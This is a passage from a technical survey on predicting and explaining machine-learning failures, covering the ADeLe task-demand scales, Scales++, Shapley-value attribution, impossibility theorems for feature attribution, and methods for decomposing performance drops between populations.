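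In five further models, a high score required two features together, and the agent found both in four of the five. In another five, either feature was enough, and the agent found both in only one. For a model that favoured benches that were wooden or on a beach, it named traditional park benches in natural settings. Li and colleagues think the agent probably stops once it has found one of the features. If a machine's failures had two alternative causes, an operator might fix the one that the agent named and wrongly believe that the failures were over.

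The team also ran the agent on widely used models. The agent concluded that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On real photographs, the average score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one, a larger gap than on generated images (0.54 and 0.33). For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the gap for wine glasses shrank from 0.06 on generated images to 0.01 on real ones. However, the researchers selected the real photographs rather than editing them. Pedestrians on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera or less hidden, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the crosswalk itself.

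The agent was less accurate when the planted habit was unusual, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's expectations limit the explanations it considers. These expectations may also have helped it with ordinary habits, since anyone might guess that a vase detector relies on flowers.

Several of the same researchers found evidence of this problem in a different task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent designed experiments to explain parts of language models that earlier studies had already analysed. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to have memorised at least one of the published findings and could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that received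 a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step did about as well. The habits planted in the vision models have no published answers to memorise, but a language model could still guess them. Asking it to name each habit from the object alone, before any experiment, would show how much the agent's experiments add.

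## ADeLe: task demands as the conditions of a language model's success

When a language model answers written questions, the conditions that affect its success are properties of the question, such as how much chemistry it requires or how long the working is, rather than weather or camera angle. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, chose 18 such properties, which they call demands, and had a language model rate more than 16,000 test questions on each. They named the rated collection ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", and used it to describe 15 language models and predict which questions each would answer correctly. Unlike MindfuL's topics, the demands had names and definitions from the start, because people wrote them.

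### Eighteen demands and a scale for guessing

Eleven of the demands are abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other minds. Five are kinds of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, can make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Each demand has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example questions for each level.

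In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble may be at level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same for every demand, so they tied the levels to how many people could answer correctly. Their rule of thumb is that one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Most five-year-olds answer the marble question correctly, so the rule can't be right for it. The levels are therefore judgements about questions rather than measured success rates.

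Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared already online, in textbooks or in tests. A model may have memorized the answer to a familiar question. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten easy additions that all have to be right are harder than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A further scale, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options and close to 100% for a good open question.

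### How GPT-4o rated the questions

The 16,108 questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They include law-school admission tests, medical calculations and olympiad mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every question on each of 18 demands, producing 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received one rubric and one question, and reasoned step by step before giving a level.

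Five of the authors checked a sample of 900 ratings, 50 per demand. Three people rated each question independently and then settled larger disagreements by discussion. The team measured agreement with the index

*r* = 1 − *s*²/σ²,

where *s*² is the variance of the ratings a question received and σ² is the variance if the raters had chosen levels at random. The average was 0.83 among the people before their discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus. These values sound high, but two raters who always differed by exactly one level would also score 0.83. GPT-4o was therefore typically off by a little less than a level on a scale that has only six.

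Some errors were much larger. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the people rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4, although biology is a natural science. Such a mistake doesn't necessarily make a forecast worse, because the question still counts as one that requires knowledge, but an explanation based on the rating would name the wrong field.

GPT-4o also rated the questions on the correctness of their answer keys, objectivity and clarity, and the team removed the 16% that received the lowest rating on any of the three. A researcher who reviewed 50 of the answer keys GPT-4o had judged wrong agreed with it on 32% and was unsure about 62%. Some of the removed questions may have been too hard for GPT-4o, which would make the remaining set a little too easy for it and for similar models.

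### From a record of answers to an ability profile

Rating the questions describes the tasks. To describe a language model on the same scales, the software needs only that model's own answers:

1. The model answers every question in the collection.
2. For each level of a demand, the software takes the questions at that level on which no other demand is higher, and calculates the share that the model got right.
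3. It fits a falling S-shaped curve to these shares.
4. The level at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's ability for that demand.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It therefore has an even chance of answering a question correctly at level 4.3, a better chance at level 3 and a worse one at level 5. Its average score on the 3,785 questions used to estimate this ability was 62%. If each of the hardest questions appeared 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each level would not change.

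The fit also includes an invented point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half the total weight. The collection has no questions rated above 5, so abilities above 5, which several of the best models have, are extrapolations towards that point. The profile for modelling other minds is less certain than the rest because it relies on only about 300 questions.

The profiles differ between models in sensible ways. A model's knowledge abilities depend mostly on its size. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, are better at logic, quantities and identifying relevant information. They are also better at modelling other minds, which the team found more surprising.

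### Tracing a failure to one demand

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with four abilities, (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question with the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting each demand from the matching ability gives 1, −2, 3 and 2. Only the second difference is negative, so the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. If that ability were logical reasoning, an operator could use a stronger reasoning model or divide the problem into easier steps.

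*Nature* published the study in 2026, and its supplement contains a formula that turns such differences into a probability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) first convert each difference between ability *a* and demand *d* into a chance of success,

σ(*a* − *d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)).

In the example, the four chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The formula takes a kind of average over all the demands and the chance of guessing. Without the guessing term, the ordinary average is 67%. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four chances, gives more weight to low values but is still 52%. Neither clearly predicts failure. The problem gets worse with more demands. If 17 demands each have a chance of 90% and one has 12%, the geometric mean is 80%.

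So the formula doesn't match the explanation, in which one missing ability is enough to cause failure. It can still rank questions fairly well, because a gap in any ability lowers the average. The version that ranked best lies between the two averages. It had an ROC area of 0.76, but its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points.

The team's more accurate predictor is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. It takes in a question's demands and unguessability but not the model's ability profile. The forecast and the explanation therefore come from different calculations. The forest might lower its forecast because a question is hard to guess, while an operator comparing abilities with demands would attribute the low forecast to logic. Shapley values could divide each of the forest's forecasts among the 19 scales, which would at least explain the forecast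 the operator receives.

### Forecasts for familiar and new questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of the 15 language models. They compared it with a forest that took in an embedding of the question's words, and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The calibration error below comes from grouping questions with similar forecasts and averaging the gap between the forecast and the actual success rate. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

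| | Demands | Embedding | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ROC area, new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| ROC area, new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, familiar tasks | 1 point | 3 points | 4 points |
| Calibration error, new tasks | 2 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Calibration error, new benchmarks | 4 points | 11 points | 12 points |

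On familiar tasks, the predictor using the 19 numbers ranked questions as well as a fine-tuned language model did, and its probabilities were more accurate. It ranked questions better than the fine-tuned model on tasks and benchmarks it had not trained on, where most of the methods in earlier sections had trouble. Even so, its ranking became noticeably worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. The area fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

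The embedding's area of 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing, may result from how the test was designed. Suppose a language model gets 90% right on one benchmark and 30% on another. A predictor that learned only the average success rate on one benchmark and was tested on the other would forecast 30% for the first and 90% for the second. If the team pooled the forecasts for all the benchmarks, such reversals would push the area below 0.5. The comparison with the fine-tuned Llama is therefore more informative.

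The results on familiar tasks are also less impressive than they look, because a predictor could do well by recognising which task a question comes from. In *Messier* (2026), which collects the results of AI agents on many benchmarks, predicting a task's difficulty from the average for its benchmark scored 0.47, where higher is better, and a model that used full task descriptions scored only 0.51. The descriptions helped more clearly in predicting differences between tasks in the same benchmark. For ADeLe, a baseline that predicts the average success rate of its task for every question would show how much the demands improve the predictions.

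Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 88% is probably the area under the ROC curve misread as accuracy. That area was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. It measures only how well the predictions rank successes above failures, so the accuracy could be higher or lower. Always predicting success for GPT-4o would already be right 71% of the time.

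### Which demands mattered most

To measure the influence of a demand, the team shuffled its levels among the questions and recorded how much worse the forecasts became. Averaged over the 15 models, six scales stood out:

- calibrating knowns and unknowns, which means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge
- unguessability
- knowledge of formal sciences, such as mathematics
- learning and abstraction
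- logical reasoning
- identifying relevant information

The order varied by model family. Unguessability came first for the Llama models, and calibrating knowns and unknowns came first for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models.

Shuffling can understate the importance of a demand when a related one carries much of the same information. Retraining the predictor with fewer inputs gives a better idea of what each group contributes. These are the ROC areas:

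| Inputs to the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most influential | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A single rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Six scales predict nearly as well as 19, so an operator would lose little by reading a much shorter explanation. Atypicality, volume and unguessability rank familiar questions fairly well by themselves, although none of them is an ability or a kind of knowledge. Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that many benchmarks do not measure what their designers intended.

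Unguessability is one of the predictor's most useful inputs, but it may not help in ordinary use. People seldom give a chatbot ten options to choose from, so most of their questions would have nearly the same value on this scale.

### Is the explanation causal?

Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as "causal", and say the method can be used to explore what would happen if a model's ability rose or a question's demand fell. But their evidence consists of correlations in existing test questions, and hard questions tend to be demanding in several ways at once. The ratings for learning and abstraction correlate above 0.8 with two other demands. The procedure for measuring abilities only partly separates the demands. It excludes a question from the slice for logic at level 4 if another demand is at level 5, but not if abstraction is also at 4, so the curves for logic and abstraction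 may rely on many of the same answers.

The supplement's analysis of OlymMATH, a mathematics benchmark, shows how hard it is to tell which demand lowers a model's performance. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 62% of the easy questions and 13% of the hard ones correctly. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the hard set's higher reasoning demands, but that set also has higher atypicality, volume and demands for monitoring one's own thinking. They consider these other increases too small to be decisive, which is plausible, but comparing two ready-made sets of questions can't confirm it.

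The same kind of profile is more convincing as a warning against a hasty explanation. RIMO, another mathematics benchmark, has some problems with numerical answers and others that require written proofs. The RIMO paper attributes the lower scores on proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. But the ratings show that the proofs also require much more verbal expression, and the graders used a different method for them, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models reason badly.

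Text is easy to edit, so researchers could test the causal claim by changing one demand at a time. Removing the answer options from a question raises its unguessability without changing its subject. Combining ten easy problems raises the volume, and replacing a specialist term with its definition lowers the demand for knowledge. If the model's success changed as its profile predicts, the explanation would have much better support. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that gives a model hints matched to the demands of the task, such as restating the task in simpler terms when verbal comprehension matters. Researchers could run a similar test by checking whether these hints help more than hints for a randomly chosen demand.

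### Does the annotator just rate difficulty?

When GPT-4o rates a question at level 4 for logic, it may partly be reacting to how hard the question looks overall. The 18 ratings would then all reflect the same impression. They could still predict failure well, but their names would mean little. The demand that mattered most fits this suspicion, because a question is hard almost by definition if it is hard to tell what you know about it.

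Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o for a single rating of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5. This rating predicted success less well than the full set of scales (last row of the table above). The gap was 0.11 on familiar and new tasks but only 0.05 on new benchmarks. (The supplement's captions for new tasks and new benchmarks appear to be swapped, since the comparison figures in each belong to the other table.) On new benchmarks, the single rating also did slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama. For two of the DeepSeek models, it did slightly better than the full set of 19 scales. The scales were still clearly better calibrated, with an average error of 4 points against 9 for the single rating.

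So the demands contain more than an impression of difficulty, but that impression can account for much of their ability to rank questions from new benchmarks. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the single rating has only five possible values, which leaves many questions tied, and because it need not reflect how easy a question is to guess. Adding unguessability to the single rating would make a fairer baseline.

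The forecasts are unlikely to depend on GPT-4o recognising, as it rates the questions, which ones it would fail itself. Its own successes were the most predictable of all 15 models, which fits that explanation. But GPT-4o remained the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead, and the ROC areas averaged over all the models barely changed. Ratings from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B agreed less well with people and predicted less well, with an average area of 0.80 on familiar tasks. The forecasts could still depend on a general sense of difficulty that different language models share.

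Zhou and colleagues include atypicality, volume and unguessability as controls for confounding. For example, a model may fail obscure law questions because it lacks legal knowledge or because it never saw similar questions in training. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing law questions with the same atypicality rating. The ability curves do not make this comparison. At each level of knowledge demand, they include questions with atypicality up to that same level, so the two can rise together. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that fully controlling for these scales would need further analysis.

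Atypicality is also hard for an annotator to judge. GPT-4o can estimate whether a question looks like a textbook exercise, but it can't check whether the assessed model trained on it. A direct test would compare published questions with new ones that experts write to match them on every other demand. If the model did better on the published questions, familiarity would explain part of its success.

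### Scales++: choosing a small test

Rating a new question on every demand takes 18 requests to GPT-4o, which may cost more than asking the assessed model for an answer. The cost is easier to justify when the same ratings can be reused for many models. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratings to choose a small part of a benchmark, then estimates a model's score on the whole benchmark from that part.

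They rate each question on 16 of the demands, reduce the 16 ratings to three numbers with UMAP, and group similar questions with *k*-means. Allen used the same two tools to find strategies. The model answers one question from each group, and weighting each answer by the size of its group gives a first estimate of the model's score. A second estimate comes from curves that relate success to each demand, similar to ADeLe's ability curves. The final score is a weighted average of the two estimates.

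Scales++ estimated the full score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of six benchmarks, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points using 0.25% of the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of about 2,500 questions, the error was 2.9 points using a 2% sample, or about 50 questions. The gain over random sampling may be small, because 50 random questions would give an average error of about 3.4 points for a model that gets 10% of the test right. The clearer benefit is that Scales++ needs no earlier results, while competing methods choose questions based on how hundreds of other models did on them. Bean and colleagues estimate that their method takes less than an eighteenth as much preparation as those methods.

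They also trained a small network to predict the ratings from a language model's internal representation of a question. The network rated the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes. With a similar network, ADeLe's forecasts could take little enough compute to run on every question a person asks, although the network's errors would add to GPT-4o's.

### Newer models and agents

The 15 models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and the best, o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Much stronger models have appeared since. If a model answers almost every question correctly, the questions can't show where its abilities end, and the predictor has few failures to learn from. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. They would also need many more questions at those levels. The project's website, the Leverhulme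 Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, still presents the original questions and model profiles. Other researchers have begun to extend the approach from what a model can do to what it tends to do, as in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

The most capable systems now often work as agents, which carry out many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The wording of an agent's task is a much weaker guide to its difficulty. "Fix the failing login" may mean changing one line in a tidy program or a week of work in a messy one. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports that predictions for coding agents improve when the predictor also receives the state of the existing code, the tests and the correct solution. An operator has the existing code before assigning a task but not the correct solution, so a predictor that depends on the solution can help someone design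 a benchmark but can't be used to foresee an agent's failure on a new task.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses only information available before the agent starts. Its data cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, with descriptions of the task, the environment and the actions the agent can take. The 497 agents combine 216 language models with 90 scaffolds, the software through which a model acts. The same model may fail a task with one scaffold and complete it with another that has better tools. A rating of the task alone can't explain that difference, so a forecast for an agent also has to include the scaffold as a condition.

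## When the named condition is not the cause

Most of the methods described so far learn from a record of successes and failures. Several causes can fit the same record equally well, and better software does not solve this because the record lacks the cases that would distinguish them.

### Dry days and wet nights

Suppose the log of a car's obstacle detector contains equal numbers of images from dry days and wet nights, and nothing else. The detector is wrong on 5% of the dry-day images and 25% of the wet-night images. At least four explanations fit the log perfectly, but they predict different error rates for the missing combinations:

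| Explanation | Dry day | Wet night | Dry night | Wet day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness causes the extra errors | 5% | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Water causes them | 5% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Each adds 10 points | 5% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Only the combination causes them | 5% | 25% | 5% | 5% |

Forty images of dry nights would help much more than a million more images of dry days and wet nights, which would not rule out any of the four explanations. If darkness is the whole cause, about ten of the forty should be errors, and if darkness alone is harmless, about two. A rule that blames darkness when there are six or more errors would be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case. Under the third explanation, about six would be errors, so testing it would take more images. If the detector does well on dry nights, the team still needs images from a wet day to find out whether water is enough by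 itself to cause the errors.

The confusion does no harm while the car drives only on dry days and wet nights, because a forecast of 25% for a wet night is right under all four explanations. But it matters when an engineer has to choose between brighter headlamps and a water-repellent lens, or when the car first drives on a dry night.

### Filling in an absent condition

A performance predictor trained on this log could use darkness, water or both and make the same forecasts for the log. Which it uses depends on the learning algorithm. A linear model with a penalty on large weights splits the effect equally between the two, while a decision tree uses one of them, more or less arbitrarily.

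The average forecast is 15%, so an attribution for a wet night has 10 points to divide. The Shapley value requires a forecast for the case where only darkness is known, and there are two common ways to fill in the missing value for water. The interventional version draws it from the whole log, so half of the values are "dry". The conditional version draws it only from the dark images, which are all wet. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two agree only when the features are independent. Here they are as dependent as they can be:

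| Predictor relies on | Version | Credit for darkness | Credit for water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Interventional | 10 | 0 |
| Water | Interventional | 0 | 10 |
| Either one | Conditional | 5 | 5 |

The interventional credits correctly show which input the predictor uses. The conditional credits are the same for both predictors, because anyone who knows that it is dark also knows that it is wet. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional version. SHAP's original justification used the conditional version, but its software approximates that with the interventional one, so they consider parts of SHAP correct despite that justification.

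Neither version shows why the detector fails. "Interventional" refers to changing the inputs of the predictor, and nobody dries the road.

As with MindfuL's topic shares, the interventional version runs the predictor on inputs unlike any in its training data, in this case dry nights. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this an out-of-distribution problem. Suppose a flexible predictor gives 5% for any day, 25% for a wet night and 90% for a dry night. Training never corrected the 90% because the data included no dry nights. The interventional credits for a wet night are +26.25 points for darkness and −16.25 for water, which wrongly suggests that rain makes night driving safer. Some statisticians prefer the conditional version for this reason.

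*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which fills in the missing values using knowledge of what causes what. Suppose the predictor relies on water. If the roads are wet at night because of dew, darkness causes the water, and each gets 5 points. If darkness and water are both just more common in winter, water gets all 10 points and darkness gets none. This is a sensible way to include indirect effects, but someone has to supply the causal knowledge.

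In every version, darkness and water together account for the 10 points. Naming the pair is therefore the safest answer we can draw from the log, and "wet nights" is still useful as a warning. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that crediting single features can fail, even for very simple functions, when one group of features is correlated, and that crediting groups can avoid this.

### One credit, opposite predictors

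Even when the conditions are independent, an attribution may not show what would happen if one of them changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method with two properties. Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the forecast and the average forecast:

Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

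A predictor with a single condition shows the difficulty. Suppose it forecasts the error rate from the light, which has five levels that are equally common in the log. Completeness alone then fixes the credit, as the forecast minus the average. The light is now at level 3:

| Predictor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Credit at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
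| A | 20% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 5% | 20% | +5 |
| B | 20% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 5% | 20% | +5 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5% | 20% | +5 |
| D | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 0 |

One more level of light raises the forecast error rate for A, lowers it for B and doesn't change it for C, yet all three have the same credit. C and D are identical near level 3 but have different credits because they differ at level 5. The credit compares the present light with all the light in the log, but an operator wants to know the effect of a small change from the present level.

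The main theorem extends this to any number of features. A user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour apart near an input, such as a forecast that rises with a feature and one that falls. The user applies some rule to the credits. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise rising models with probability *a* and falling models with probability *b*, then

*a* + *b* ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

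The theorem assumes that the log contains some values of the feature outside the small range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the kind of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible.

The guarantee has to hold for every model of that kind, including contrived ones, so the theorem doesn't show whether credits mislead for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. They trained ten networks on each, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, both at finding the direction that raises the output and at finding the features that matter most. Simpler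 methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so the table results are a better guide for a predictor that takes in 20 topics or 19 task demands.

Some questions still have reliable answers. If the model is linear, the credits reveal it exactly. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the input, is reliable for very small changes. For larger ones, the user can simply change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries *n* random values within a distance δ of the current one and reports whether the output moves by more than ε. It never gives a false alarm, and it detects a feature that matters with probability

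1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ,

where *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs detect 92% of such features. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs, which is still quick for a small performance predictor. MindfuL could easily have added such a test to its list of influential topics, to show how the forecast would change if there were a little less of Topic 1.

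### Dividing a drop between two populations

Operators often notice a problem when a system's average performance falls after a move to a new place. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide such a drop among the things that changed. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. Each variable has a mechanism, the way its values depend on its direct causes. They treat the mechanisms as the players in a Shapley calculation, where the value of a set of mechanisms is the change in performance when only that set switches from the old place to the new one.

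Suppose a detector moves from a city where 20% of driving is at night to one where 50% is. It makes errors on 5% of daytime images in both. At night it makes errors on 25% in the old city and 35% in the new one, which has fewer street lamps. The overall error rate rises from 9% to 20%. If only the share of night driving had changed, it would have risen to 15%, and if only the night-time error rate had changed, to 11%:

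| Order | Added by more night driving | Added by harder nights |
|---|---|---|
| More night driving first | 15 − 9 = 6 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| Harder nights first | 20 − 11 = 9 | 11 − 9 = 2 |
| Average | 7.5 | 3.5 |

Nobody observed a city with the new amount of night driving and the old street lamps, so the method estimates the error rate for such a city by reweighting the old city's images. Night images count 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and daytime images 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, which gives an error rate of 15%. This works only if the old data include some of everything found in the new city. If the old city's log had no night images, there would be none to reweight.

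The graph matters because opposite causal directions can produce the same drop in performance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts *y* as φ*x*. In the first case, *y* causes *x*, and the average of *y* changes from μ₁ to μ₂. In the second, *x* causes *y*, and the average of *x* changes by the same amount. The squared error rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases, but the whole rise is due to *y* in the first and to *x* in the second. Data alone usually can't show which case holds, so someone has to know the causal direction already.

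The main test on real data used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model was trained on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. Its Brier score worsened by 0.0366, of which the method attributed 0.0108, or 29.5%, to the patients' ages. Training a new model with more data on older Midwestern patients reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%.

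This is good evidence that the method can find a real shift, but the test was easier than it looks. The original drop was small, so the team had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data. Collecting more older patients largely reversed that removal. An earlier study had inferred the causal graph from the same database, and nobody knows how much of the drop was actually due to age.

The method is less useful for images. In a test on tissue slides from five hospitals, it attributed most of the loss of accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in how the images relate to tumours. The graph treated a whole image as a single variable, so the method couldn't trace the loss to the stain, the scanner or any other property that a technician could correct.

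### A decomposition without the full graph

Few engineers have a reliable causal graph of their data. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, need only a division of the variables into two groups. The baseline variables, *W*, are ideally ones that come earlier in the causal order, such as age and sex. The others, *Z*, might be diagnoses. The method splits the drop into three terms:

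Λ = Λ_W + Λ_Z + Λ_Y.

Λ_W is the change in performance when only the mix of baseline variables shifts. Λ_Z is the further change when *Z* shifts too, and Λ_Y is the remaining change, which occurs because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. The shifts are applied in this fixed order instead of being averaged over all orders, as under the Shapley rule. In the two-city example, this would attribute 6 points to more night driving and 5 to harder nights, compared with 7.5 and 3.5 under the Shapley rule.

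The method then divides Λ_Z and Λ_Y among individual variables. It scores a set of variables *s* by how well a shift in those variables alone reproduces the pattern of the drop across groups of people:

*v*(*s*) = 1 − E[(Δₛ − Δ)²] / E[Δ²],

where Δ is the rise in errors in a group under the full shift and Δₛ is the rise when only *s* shifts. Suppose the errors rise by 10 points for young patients and 2 for old ones, in groups of equal size. A shift in one diagnosis that gives rises of 8 and 2 scores 1 − 4/104, or 0.96. A shift in another that gives 2 and 10 has exactly the right average, but it scores 1 − 128/104, or −0.23, because it puts the errors in the wrong group. The Shapley rule then turns the scores for sets into credits for single variables.

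In a simulation, the team changed one variable directly, which also changed a second variable that depends on it. Their method gave more credit to the first variable, while three existing methods gave more to the second. A simple comparison of averages generally has this problem because it detects every change, including those caused by the original one.

Singh and colleagues also studied a model from a San Francisco hospital that predicts whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for patients with heart failure. Nearly every variable differed between the two populations, but the method attributed most of the drop to the mix of diagnoses, mainly drug-related conditions and mental or substance-use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients report present or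 past substance use. The confidence intervals showed that there were too few data to rank the two diagnoses.

The accuracy of a model that predicts who has public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the same inputs led to different outcomes in the two states. Annual income contributed most. This shows that the link between income and insurance differs in a way that matters to the model, but not why it differs. The team suggests that the cost of living may differ between the states, but this is a guess.

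The method can't divide the part of the drop that comes from the baseline variables, and it requires the two populations to overlap. Singh and colleagues warn that the credits depend on which variables are included. If the heart-failure patients also had unstable housing and nobody recorded it, the diagnoses might get credit for the effect of housing. A team that suspects this can record the missing variable or try a change on some of the patients. The method still narrows the search. A later study, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), looks for the subgroups with the largest drops.

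### A feature that is always zero

A log with only dry days and wet nights at least includes both darkness and water, but a test may lack a condition altogether. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that two models can then behave identically in every test even though one will fail in use.

Consider two linear models that decide whether the way ahead is blocked. Each computes a score and answers "blocked" if the score is above zero:

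Model A: *s* = 2*x* − 1

Model B: *s* = 2*x* − 1 − 8*v*

Here *x* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the image looks like an obstacle, and *v* is 1 if a certain sticker is in view and 0 otherwise. No test image contains the sticker, so the two models give the same score on every test image. If A is 90% accurate in the tests, so is B, and they also match on any other measure based on the inputs, the right answers and the outputs, such as the Brier score. With a sticker in view, B's score can't exceed 2 − 1 − 8 = −7, so it always answers "free". If 40% of scenes in use have a sticker and half of those are blocked, B's accuracy falls to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, while A's stays at 90%.

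Shakhovska and colleagues compare the reasons behind the models' predictions using the models' sensitivities, which for a linear model are the sizes of its weights. These are (2, 0) for A and (2, 8) for B. Fidelity is the cosine similarity of the two lists, 4/(2 × √68), or about 0.24, where 1 means identical proportions. Their separation theorem states that for any fidelity gap below 1 and any accuracy loss below one half, some pair of models has at least those differences but identical test results, so an alarm that uses only the test results would go off as often for the good model as for the bad one.

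A performance predictor trained on those tests also can't distinguish A from B, and neither can an attribution. SHAP calculates the sticker's credit by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and the average. That is −8 × (0 − 0) = 0 on every test image, so SHAP would give A and B the same explanations. Someone would have to look at the weight itself to see the difference.

A second theorem covers features that are nearly absent. Suppose one test image in 1,000 contains the sticker. In 10,000 tests, A makes about 1,000 errors and B about 1,004, a difference too small to notice. A slice search might also miss it, because SliceLine ignores groups smaller than 1% of the data by default. In general, the gap between the models' test results shrinks towards zero as the feature becomes rarer, while the gap between their weights can stay large.

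The theorem shows only that such pairs exist. Shakhovska and colleagues call their construction an "existence witness" and do not claim that deployed models usually contain such a feature. Ordinary training would not produce B from data without stickers. A linear model that starts with zero weights would leave the sticker's weight at zero, because the sticker never affects the errors. A neural network might keep a small random weight from the start of training. A large weight suggests that the training data contained stickers and the tests did not, perhaps because somebody tampered with the training data.

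### The competence envelope

As a remedy, Shakhovska and colleagues propose checking a model's reasons as well as its results. The competence envelope is the range of operating conditions in which both pass. They check results by coverage, which is how often the model's set of possible answers includes the right one. The target is 90%, and the model passes at 88% or more. They check reasons by explanation drift, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's sensitivities and those of a reference model. Drift must not exceed 0.20.

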